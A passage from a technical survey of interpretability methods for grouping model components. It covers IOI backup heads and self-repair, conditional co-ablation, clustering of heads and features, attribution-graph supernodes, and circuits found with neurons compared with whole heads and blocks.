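Layer 10 contains one name mover, four backups and the stronger negative name mover, L10H7. The effects of the name mover and backups sum to +0.83, but L10H7 has an effect of −1.25, so the total for the layer's circuit heads is −0.42. In layer 9, the helpful effects sum to +0.63 and the harmful ones to −0.50. These sums leave out interactions and heads outside the circuit, so they are not the effects of patching whole layers, but they show how much the heads' individual effects could cancel in a layer total.

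The absolute values of all 26 effects sum to 11.5. Grouping the heads by layer cancels 2.7 of this within groups, while grouping them by role cancels 1.7. Less cancels in the role groups mainly because they keep the two negative name movers separate from the other heads. The remaining cancellation comes from three harmful heads in groups named for helpful roles: L9H6 among the name movers, and L11H2 and L9H0 among the backups.

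Role groups also make interactions easier to interpret. All measured interactions between S-inhibition heads and heads in earlier role groups are negative, while those between S-inhibition heads and negative name movers are all positive. Grouping heads by layer instead would mix the positive interactions between layers 8 and 10 with those of name mover L10H0, which are probably negative because L10H0 relies on the S-inhibition heads.

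Wang and colleagues could not have discovered the backups in the same way if they had used whole layers as units. The three name movers are in layers 9 and 10, which also contain six of the eight backups and L10H7. Patching both layers would have disabled the name movers along with most of the heads that respond to their absence.

However, role groups take more work to define than layers, which are known before any experiment. Wang and colleagues had to analyze individual heads in detail to identify the roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that the IOI circuit has unusually distinct groups, and that interactions would be harder to interpret in a task whose mechanisms are spread across many components.

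Testing a circuit by removing role groups can also make it look complete when it isn't. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by removing a set K of the circuit's heads from both the isolated circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should score about the same afterwards. The gaps were small when K was a role group or a random set, but a greedy search for the worst K found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

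Most of the sets the search found mix several roles. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Knocking out such a set can disable parts of several routes at once, leaving the full model with alternatives that the isolated circuit lacks. Knocking out one role at a time revealed the gaps in a simpler circuit without the backup name movers and negative name movers, but not what the 26-head circuit still leaves out.

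### Ranking heads after disabling the name movers

Gong and colleagues turned the group knockout into a general search method, conditional co-ablation. The experimenter supplies a primary set, here the three name movers, and the method ranks all other heads as follows:

1. Disable one head in the intact model and record the change in the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Disable the primary set, then disable the same head as well, and record the further change.
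3. Calculate the size of each change. The head's score is the second size minus the first.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This variance is averaged over prompts, and computing it does not require knowing the correct answer. For the 141 candidates, the method takes 283 runs per prompt, compared with 567 if each candidate's interaction with each name mover were measured separately.

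For any single logit, the interaction M between the head and the primary set is the second change minus the first. The score, however, compares only the sizes of the changes, not their direction.

Gong and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the ranking recovers the eight documented backup heads. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a random ranking gives 0.5.

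| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers disabled | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation (difference between the two effects) | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from subtracting the intact effect, because otherwise heads that are important in both conditions rank above the backups. Even with the subtraction, only four of the eight backups are among the top eight heads, and about six are among the top 20.

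The labels are biased towards methods that disable the name movers, because Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers to choose the backups. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. It contains five heads, three of them documented backups, that attend to and copy the correct name but contribute little to the output. The AUC on this set was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for effects in the intact model.

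The AUC depends heavily on which heads form the primary set. It was 0.94 with the three name movers, 0.69 with the S-inhibition heads, 0.36 with induction heads, and about 0.40 with random sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered it to 0.74. A poorly chosen group can therefore make the backups as hard to detect as they are when patching one head at a time.

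To test whether the top eight heads cause the compensation, Gong and colleagues disabled the name movers while holding those eight heads at their normal outputs, so that the eight could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by a further 0.57 when they held the documented backups fixed instead, and by 0.27 with random sets of eight heads, though results for the random sets varied widely. Holding fixed the eight heads whose activity correlates most with the name movers' lowered it by 1.97, although only three of those heads are documented backups. Much of the compensation therefore comes from heads outside the documented list.

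Conditional co-ablation also reduced the gap between the circuit and the full model. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both and compared how much each lost. The losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups and 0.24 with the method's top eight heads.

Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The average rank correlation between a head's score and its measured contribution to repair was 0.12 over 12 tests on four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small. In eight other models, the heads the method selected completed a circuit for repeated text better than random heads did, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

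### Recruited backups or existing opposition

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In the usual description, backup heads contribute little until the name movers fail, then take over their function. Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that the opposition already present in the intact model is proportional to the name movers' signal, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition.

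They tested this by changing the signal gradually instead of deleting it. In GPT-2 small they used 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged, and adjusted the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 together. A dose λ of +1 leaves both heads unchanged, 0 sets them halfway between their outputs on the two prompts, and −1 gives them their outputs from the other prompt. At each dose, the contribution of a later head r is the loss in the logit difference when its own output is replaced with the one from the other prompt. The proposed law is

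contribution of r = own + γλ,

where own and γ are constants for each head, apart from a separate value of own for each prompt in the pair. A head that switched on only after the name movers failed would not follow a straight line.

Seven of the ten later heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. L10H1 and L10H6 had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The lines also predicted the results at two doses not used to fit them. Since both doses lay between fitted ones, this mainly shows that the response is smooth.

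The result for the tenth head, L11H10, depended on which heads were grouped with it. Its response was curved until Ahmad and colleagues added L10H7 to the set of heads they adjusted. The response then became almost straight, and its slope nearly quadrupled to −0.27. Before that, L10H7 had been free to respond to the changes, which hid most of L11H10's own response.

The slopes can be compared with the interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured. The right-hand column of the table shows −γ, the rise in a head's contribution when the dose falls from +1 to 0.

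| Head | Interaction with the three name movers | Rise as L9H6 and L9H9 lose their signal |
|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | +1.52 | 0.886 |
| L11H2 | +0.60 | 0.127 |
| L10H2 | +0.26 | 0.084 |
| L10H6 | +0.10 | 0.012 |
| L11H9 | +0.07 | 0.018 |
| L10H1 | +0.02 | 0.004 |
| L10H10 | −0.02 | 0.018 |

The same three heads respond most in both studies, and in the same order, even though the studies used different prompts and disabled different sets of name movers. L10H1, an official backup, hardly responds in either study. The results differ most clearly for L10H6, which has a small but reliable interaction in one study and no measurable slope in the other. The prompts could explain this difference, because swapping the names usually produces weaker interactions than using three random names.

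The disagreement is therefore more about interpretation than about measurements. Ahmad and colleagues call every head with a negative slope a counterweight, but a negative slope does not mean the head opposes the correct answer in the intact model. L10H7 and L11H2 do oppose it, and patching the name movers turns their effects from negative to positive, which fits the idea of released opposition. L10H2 already helps slightly in the intact model and helps much more after the patching, which is closer to what most people would call a backup. L10H0 also has a negative slope, although it is a name mover with an effect of +0.38.

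Conditional co-ablation is better suited to finding heads like L10H2 than heads like L10H7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a change in L10H7's effect from −1.25 to +0.27, the largest change of any head in the table, but the effect became smaller in magnitude. A score based on growth in magnitude would tend to rank such a head low, while Ahmad and colleagues' slope ranks it first. The methods therefore emphasise different parts of the compensation. The direct contributions measured by Gong and colleagues suggest that heads outside the backup group supply about half of this compensation.

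Gong and colleagues also found evidence that the response is gradual. They reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25% and measured the size of the backups' outputs relative to normal. It rose almost evenly, from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. This is hard to reconcile with the backups switching on only when the name movers fail completely, although averaging over eight heads and many prompts could smooth out sudden changes in individual cases.

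Holding heads at their normal outputs shows that their responses matter. It can't show whether a head that promotes the correct name grew stronger or one that suppresses it grew weaker, because it blocks both changes. Distinguishing them requires measuring the sign of each head's effect before and after the intervention.

Both groups tested whether normalisation could explain their results, because Rushing and Nanda had found that it causes part of self-repair. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation scaling factors at their normal values, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth. In larger models that classify statements as true or false, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation.

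## Groups found by clustering heads and features

For most behaviours, nobody has done the kind of detailed work that sorted the IOI heads into roles, so researchers have tried to find groups automatically by clustering components that behave alike. The groups depend on the measure of similarity, and the methods below compare when heads focus their attention, which text activates a feature, or which output tokens a feature promotes. None of these methods measures interactions directly, so researchers need to test a cluster separately before treating it as a functional unit.

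### Clustering heads by co-activation

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, groups heads that tend to focus on the same texts:

1. Run the model on 2,000 texts and record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any single position. A high value means the head focuses on one token, and a low value means it spreads its attention.
2. Replace each value with +1 if it is above the head's own median and −1 if it is not. Every head then counts as active on half of the texts.
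3. Use logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the others. The coefficients give a coupling J for each pair of heads, which is the association that remains after accounting for the other heads.
4. Treat the absolute value of J as the strength of the connection between two heads and apply spectral clustering. This standard method divides a network into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them.

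Xu tests one cluster per model and type of text, favouring clusters that are well separated from the rest and whose heads share a known attention pattern, such as attending to the previous token. Xu also uses these patterns to choose the number of clusters, so the method does not rely on co-activation alone.

None of the four steps uses a head's output, so the method could put GPT-2 small's name movers in the same cluster as L10H7, which attends to the same name but lowers its logit. Since step 4 ignores the sign of J, it can also group together two heads that focus on opposite halves of the texts.

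### Removing clusters of heads

To test whether the model needs a cluster, Xu zeroes the outputs of all the cluster's heads and compares the damage with that from zeroing each of five random sets of heads of the same size. If the cluster is a real circuit, removing it should raise the loss and lower the accuracy and the correct token's logit more than removing a random set does.

Xu ran this test on two ordinary transformers, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and on a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The artificial texts contain repeated patterns for the model to continue.

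| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Mean change for random sets | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −0.75 | −1.57 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | – | −0.64 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0 and 1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 | −4.88 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0 to 3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 | −3.00 |
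| OLMoE, natural, 637 texts | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, natural, other 1,363 texts | the same 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +1.2 | +0.24 |

Xu counts the first four results as passes. The clearest is OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4% while every random set slightly lowered the loss. However, the random heads for natural text came from anywhere in the model, while the clusters are all in the first four layers. Removing early layers often does the most damage, so part of the difference may come from depth. When Xu drew the random heads from the cluster's own layers, as in the artificial tests, the clusters did only about two standard deviations more damage than the average random set.

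Another weakness of the artificial test of OLMo is that the model can barely do the task, which makes the circuit hard to identify. The intact model gets only 1.0% of the answers right, and its loss of 9.47 is not far below the 10.8 expected from guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens. Removing all 16 heads of layer 0 raised the loss by 1.78, slightly less than removing the five in the cluster. Xu suggests that the other 11 heads contribute nothing or are redundant with the five. But removing random sets of five other heads from this layer raised the loss by 0.60 on average, so at least some of them matter while the cluster is intact, even though removing them all does no further damage once the cluster is gone. This negative interaction could mean that the heads work in series or that the loss was already near its ceiling.

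In Pythia on natural text, the correct logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu interprets this as redundancy, with later layers partly rebuilding what the cluster contributed. There is a simpler explanation. The loss is

log(sum of exp(logit) over all tokens) − logit of the correct token.

If the second term falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The competing logits therefore fell almost as much as the correct one, and lowering all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. Measuring a logit difference would have removed this shared shift. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that Pythia uses these heads.

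OLMoE is the case where a cluster fails the test. Its clusters on natural text were at first unrelated to the known attention patterns. Xu then sorted the texts into four sets by which experts the router had favoured and clustered the heads separately in each. In one set of 637 texts, agreement with the known patterns reached 0.191 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Ten random divisions of the texts gave at most 0.151. The co-activation pattern is therefore probably real, but removing the cluster's 22 heads lowered the loss, most of all on texts outside the set where Xu had found the cluster.

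Xu describes the output of these heads as noise that the model would perform better without. Since accuracy barely changed, removing them may also have made the model less confident in its wrong answers, which lowers the loss without improving the predictions. The correct logit fell on the 637 texts, which would count as damage under Xu's criteria, but the competing logits fell even further.

The clusters also depend on the text used. For the same model, artificial and natural text produced very different clusters, with agreement of only 0.00 to 0.15 on the same index.

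A clear attention pattern does not prove that a head performs a function either. Xu tracked heads through training. After about 1 billion tokens, the Pythia heads that would become previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as much as to a random position, but removing them lowered the loss. In OLMo, removing the heads that eventually attend to the first token already reduced accuracy after 2 billion tokens, before they had developed that pattern.

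### Attribution graphs and supernodes

There are far more features than heads, so researchers usually cluster only the features that matter for a particular prompt. They find these with an attribution graph, a type of diagram that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025 to represent one run of a model. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the features active on the prompt and the most likely output tokens. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node directly contributes to another.

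The estimates come from gradients in a simplified copy of the model, where transcoders replace the MLP blocks. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce a block's output as a sum of a few features. The copy also keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt, so that features affect each other linearly.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with thousands of nodes. The Anthropic researchers therefore grouped features by hand into supernodes, using the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the supernodes include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". The edges between them suggest the model first retrieves the state and then its capital. Grouping the features in one graph takes an experienced person one to two hours.

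Researchers check such an account by suppressing or amplifying all features of a supernode together and seeing whether the output changes as expected from the graph. The Anthropic researchers used such experiments to support their evidence that a model plans ahead when it writes rhyming poetry. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, let attention respond freely during their interventions. This test is stricter because, when attention is frozen, some of the direct effects result from the experimental setup itself.

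### ADAG

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the sorting. Their main experiments use the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features, but the steps would be the same for either:

1. Multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient of the sum of the five highest logits. Keep the neurons for which this product exceeds 0.5% of the sum.
2. Calculate two lists for each neuron. The input list gives the amount of its activation that comes from each token of the prompt. The output list gives the amount it adds to, or subtracts from, each of the five logits.
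3. For each pair of neurons on each prompt, calculate the cosine similarity a of their input lists and b of their output lists.
4. Set negative similarities to zero and take the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). If either similarity is zero, so is the result.
5. Average the results over all prompts where both neurons appear, then apply spectral clustering with a chosen number of clusters.

Steps 3 and 4 help keep neurons with opposite effects apart. If the helper and the suppressor in the four-component example respond to exactly the same words, then a = 1 and b = −1, and their similarity is 0. The harmonic mean also gives a low similarity to pairs that agree in only one respect. For a = 1 and b = 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.55. However, two neurons with no similarity can still be in the same cluster if both resemble a third.

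Arora and colleagues compared several versions on questions about state capitals. The table gives results for 64 clusters. Opposed pairs are pairs in the same cluster whose output lists have opposite signs for every logit. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how well separated the clusters are.

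| Method | Opposed pairs | Unevenness | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.0% | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary mean, negative values set to zero | 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised spectral clustering | 11.7% | 3.05 | 0.20 |
| k-means on the combined lists | 10.3% | 4.16 | 0.02 |

Much of ADAG's advantage comes from a normalisation step in the spectral clustering, which favours clusters of similar size. Without this step, the harmonic mean does not prevent opposed pairs. The count of opposed pairs also understates conflict, because it excludes pairs of neurons that conflict on only four of the five logits. A silhouette score of 0.19 means the clusters overlap considerably, so many neurons would fit a neighbouring cluster about as well.

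### Removing ADAG's clusters

Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when the question is about Dallas. Arora and colleagues set the neurons of one cluster at a time to zero. Only three of the 25 clusters they list for this prompt lowered the probability of "Austin" below 94% when zeroed. Without the cluster labelled "capital city first token", Llama gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

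Eleven of the 25 clusters are labeled as suppressing something. Removing the one labeled as suppressing southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%, while removing any one of the other ten left it between 95.3% and 96.9%. These ten may be unimportant on this prompt or redundant with each other. Removing all ten at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

The "Dallas Texas" cluster has another problem. In the hand-made graph, "Dallas" and "Texas" are separate supernodes, and their order is the evidence that the model reasons in two steps. ADAG's lists include effects along every path through the model, so a neuron that detects Dallas and a later one that represents Texas can have similar lists even if the first acts entirely through the second. Both depend on the word "Dallas" and promote "Austin". Merging them would hide their negative interaction and the order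 of the steps.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to advise taking five leftover pills at once. They divided the neurons into 20 clusters and sampled 50 answers for each change they made to a cluster. The advice was harmful in 28% of answers from the unchanged model. Setting a cluster of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" to zero raised this to 88%. Doubling a cluster of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90%.

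Another cluster is labeled "medication safety deflection". Across variants of the prompt, harmful advice was less common when this cluster had a larger attribution (correlation of −0.57). Removing the cluster on this prompt reduced the rate of harmful advice to 0%, although the label and the correlation both suggest that removing it should make harmful advice more common.

### Grouping by probe prompts

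Birardi and Paulo group transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B by how the features respond to other prompts. These features can write to several layers. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then give each feature a role and a name based on the tokens where it peaks. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" counts as a detector for that word. A feature in a later layer that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" is named "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

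In the Dallas graph, these rules sort 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. A hand-made version has 21 features in five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo compared the two with a swap test. For each of the other 49 states, they asked the model the same question about a city in that state, suppressed the state's features, amplified features from the Dallas graph, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin".

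The swap worked for 40 states with the automatic supernodes and for 38 with the hand-made ones. Amplifying the features with the greatest influence in the graph, regardless of their names, worked for at most 6. The swap never worked when the names of the hand-made supernodes were shuffled. The hand-made version amplified an average of four features per test, compared with 96.5 for the automatic one. Many of the extra features are therefore either redundant with the few that a person chose or irrelevant to the swap.

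The swap test is stronger evidence for the supernodes' names than for the boundaries between them, because it amplifies all supernodes on the same subject together, such as all those related to the state. Splitting one of these supernodes in two, or merging two of them, would not change the intervention.

Birardi and Paulo extended the test to all pairs of the 50 states and to questions about books, products and paintings. Each question has three fields, which for state capitals are the city in the prompt, the state that links it to the answer, and the capital. The researchers tried every combination of fields, so their results form a complete grouped game with three units. The table shows how often the swap succeeded at a fixed strength.

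| Fields changed | State capitals | Books |
|---|---|---|
| City / character | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| State / book | 24.1% | 63.3% |
| Capital / author | 19.8% | 10.0% |
| City and state / character and book | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| City and capital / character and author | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| State and capital / book and author | 43.6% | 66.7% |
| All three | 31.5% | 5.6% |

If the success rate is zero when nothing is changed, the interaction between state and capital is 43.6 − 24.1 − 19.8 = −0.3 points, so the two are nearly additive on this measure. The interaction between character and book is 15.6 − 8.9 − 63.3 = −56.6 points. An experimenter who merged all three fields of the book questions into one unit would find almost no effect (5.6%) and miss that changing the book field alone succeeds in 63.3% of cases.

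These interactions partly reflect the size of the disturbance, not only the way the model combines the fields. Changing more features at the same strength disturbs the model more, and some swaps failed because its output became incoherent. When Birardi and Paulo searched for a better strength after each failure, the success rate for swapping all three fields on state capitals rose from 31.4% to 43.1%. They report a best result of 72.8% for state capitals, but they chose the best combination of fields and the best strength separately for each pair. The same procedure gave 18.9% for paintings.

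Large groups can also have effects that small subsets of them don't. In swaps towards Facebook, the intervention amplifies 67 features. Amplifying only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of these did not produce the founder's name at any of four strengths, but amplifying all 67 sometimes did.

### Language models as annotators

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use the language model GPT-5 mini to group features. The model first writes a short description of each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others to these groups in batches, and merges or drops groups where necessary. Annotating a graph costs about 5 to 60 cents, depending on its size.

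The instructions require separate groups for features that represent X, features that promote the word X and features that suppress it. This has the same purpose as the clamped similarities in ADAG, but it works only if a feature's description mentions the suppression. ADAG instead calculates each neuron's effect for the prompt being studied.

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic supernodes with those that people had made for 15 graphs. They gave a language model a supernode's description and asked it to pick out which one of ten features was a member. It succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic supernodes built from the 50 most influential features, 66.6% for hand-made ones and 22.1% for random groups. In a second test, which asked for texts that activate the supernode, the automatic and hand-made supernodes scored almost the same.

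Both tests give higher scores to groups whose features have similar descriptions. A person may have good reason to group features that have different descriptions but the same function on a particular prompt, and this would lower the score. The tests therefore show that the automatic groups are easy to describe, but they don't show that each group works as a unit.

Patel and colleagues tested this more directly on 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The annotator found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Setting this supernode to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised the probability, even on questions the model originally got wrong. ADAG's single "Dallas Texas" cluster would hide the intermediate step that a separate "Texas" supernode makes visible. The two studies use different models and kinds of component,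 but the contrast shows how much the choice of groups can affect the interpretation of a graph.

The annotator has no information about a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier studies found.

### Are similar components redundant?

All these methods merge components that are similar in some respect, but similarity is only a rough guide to redundancy. In the IOI task, the heads most correlated with the name movers do much to compensate for their loss, but most of the backups that resemble name movers barely interact with them. Similar outputs also did not reliably predict interactions between layers.

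When the merged components are redundant, like a and b in the four-component example, the cluster's effect measures their joint importance but does not show that they are redundant.

An attribution graph can hide redundancy before its nodes are grouped. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to a quantity, and a later step limits this quantity to at most 1. Removing one neuron changes nothing, while removing both lowers the result from 1 to 0. The ordinary gradient is zero for both neurons, because their total is 2 and a small change leaves it above the limit. A method that keeps only neurons with large gradients would therefore discard both.

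ADAG reduces this problem by treating nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant. In this example, the step turns 2 into 1, so the constant is ½ and each neuron gets an attribution of ½. Merging the two gives 1, the correct joint effect. But two independent neurons that contribute ½ each would get the same attributions. Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases, since removing one independent neuron would lower the result to ½.

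The cluster ablations above treat each cluster as a whole, so they do not show which case applies. For the 13 neurons that respond to "pills", comparing the cluster's effect with the sum of the neurons' separate effects would need 13 more tests on the same prompt. The comparison would be worth making even for clusters whose members have nearly identical input and output lists.

### Errors of attribution graphs when several features are removed

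A standard attribution graph predicts the effect of removing several features by adding up its predictions for removing each one. It therefore predicts no interactions between features, even if they do interact in the model. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the resulting errors between neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

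Li used sparse autoencoders that score every feature and keep only the highest-scoring ones. In a published pair of autoencoders for layers 3 and 4, each keeps 16 of its 32,768 features at any position. Li set features in the earlier layer to zero and compared the predicted changes in the later layer's features with the true changes. The error is the size of the difference divided by the size of the true change, so a perfect prediction has an error of 0 and predicting no change has an error of 1.

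Part of the error comes from features that are missing from the graph. Across five published pairs, setting a single feature to zero changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept in 74% to 89% of cases. The newly kept features made up about a third of the total squared change. They were inactive before the intervention, so they were not in the graph and could not have been part of any supernode. Backup heads similarly go unnoticed while the name movers work, although Li's measurements do not show that the new features take over a lost function. The problem is much smaller for autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score.

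Li therefore proposes the margin graph, which applies the predicted changes to all feature scores and then selects the highest-scoring features again. The table gives median errors for the published pair and for autoencoders Li trained, which keep 32 features.

| Features set to zero | Standard graph, published pair | Margin graph, published pair | Standard graph, Li's autoencoders | Margin graph, Li's autoencoders |
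|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.770 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.676 | 0.371 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.590 | 0.405 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.551 | 0.458 |

The standard graph is inaccurate throughout. The margin graph is much better for one feature, but its advantage shrinks as the intervention grows, because the layer's response is no longer close to linear. For the published pair, removing 16 features removes all the active ones, and the margin graph is then slightly worse than the standard one.

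Averaging the derivatives over five points between the original and the changed activation, then selecting again, almost eliminates the error for small sets. For 16 features, the remaining error is 0.124 in the published pair and 0.004 in Li's autoencoders. But each set of features needs a new calculation, so one graph no longer works for all sets. Even for single features, rerunning the layer was faster than using the margin graph in Li's main GPU test, taking 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions compared with 10.3.

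These errors are for the next layer's features, and the effect on the model's output can differ. Li intervened on single features in sentences that test subject–verb agreement, inserted each graph's predictions into the model, and measured the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 when assuming no change. The margin graph thus predicted the output worse even though it predicted the features better. Li's test held fixed the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, which normally offsets some of the change when features enter or leave the selection.

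Errors can also grow from layer to layer. When Li passed the standard graph's predicted feature changes through a second layer, the error reached 0.884, almost as large as the error from predicting no change.

Researchers can avoid most of these errors for supernodes by running the model. Eight supernodes have only 256 possible combinations, so measuring every interaction between them takes 256 runs per prompt. The graph is still useful for choosing the features, but its edges are a poor substitute for these measurements when several supernodes change at once.

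## The same tasks studied with whole components and with neurons

Most of the circuit studies above treat an MLP block as one component, although it contains thousands of neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how much this matters by searching for circuits on the same tasks twice, once among attention heads and whole MLP blocks (coarse circuits) and once among single MLP neurons (neuron circuits).

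The six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage (CopyColors), and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The five models are two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

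A neuron here is one of the numbers an MLP block computes before its last matrix turns them into the vector added to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with the coordinates of the block's output on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and with a good scoring method they were as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. A likely reason neurons gave smaller circuits than output coordinates is that the block's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, whereas the output coordinates have no special role.

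### Scoring the units

Li and Subramani estimate the units' effects from gradients in two ways, using 1,000 prompts per task. One is EAP-IG, from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), a version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two prompts' token embeddings. Li and Subramani use five points and measure the log probability of the correct answer. Averaging helps detect units that ordinary attribution patching misses because the gradient at the clean prompt is close to zero. Hanna and colleagues found that the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than single-gradient circuits on many tasks, although circuits chosen by actual patching sometimes did better.

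*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) still multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, but alters how the gradient passes backwards through the network. Like ADAG, it treats nonlinear steps as multiplication by constants, which means holding attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. Many MLP blocks also multiply two internal numbers, u and v. Gradient times activation would assign uv to each, for a total of 2uv, so RelP halves both amounts. These rules keep the total attribution the same from layer to layer, and the method needs only one backward pass.

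### Reuse and specificity

For each example, Li and Subramani keep the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of the 1,000 per-example circuits. They then calculate three measures:

- Reuse is the average share of a per-example circuit that belongs to the task circuit. If an example's circuit has 70 units and 56 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 80%.
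- The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy when the experimenter disables its own circuit, minus the average drop from disabling the circuits of the other five tasks. If these drops are 80 and 50 percentage points, the gap is 30 points.
- Necessity compares the task circuit with a random set that has the same number of units of each type. It is the extra accuracy lost by disabling the circuit, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy.

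| Measure | Coarse, EAP-IG | Coarse, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, units set to zero (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean specificity gap, units set to their averages (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, the same heads and blocks recur across a task's examples, but disabling another task's circuit of heads and blocks harms the task almost as much as disabling its own. Few neurons recur, but those that do matter much more for their own task than for the others. The same contrast appears with RelP, but it is weaker.

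The averages include two tasks where disabling the neuron circuit has little effect. On IOI, it leaves accuracy unchanged. On Boolean logic, the intact models score only 57% to 88% when guessing would give about 50%, and necessity is low for both kinds of circuit. The other tasks have larger gaps between the effect of disabling a task's own neuron circuit and that of disabling another task's. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling a task's own neuron circuit removes all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on CopyColors and the two parts of ARC. Disabling another task's neuron circuit still removes 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these tasks, so the neuron circuits are far from independent.

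The overlap between circuits follows the same pattern. Li and Subramani divide the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. This ratio averages 0.56 for coarse EAP-IG circuits of different tasks. Neuron circuits barely overlap, except those for the two parts of ARC. The coarse circuits that EAP-IG and RelP select for the same task have an average overlap of only 0.23, so changing the scoring method changes a coarse circuit even more than changing the task does.

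Reuse can also change during training. Li and Subramani measured it in OLMo-2-1B, a model with public training checkpoints, counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was 44% to 67% within the first 32 billion tokens and then fell on every task. The model was still close to guessing on most tasks for much of this period, so the early circuits may have little to do with solving them.

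### How a shared MLP block produces this pattern

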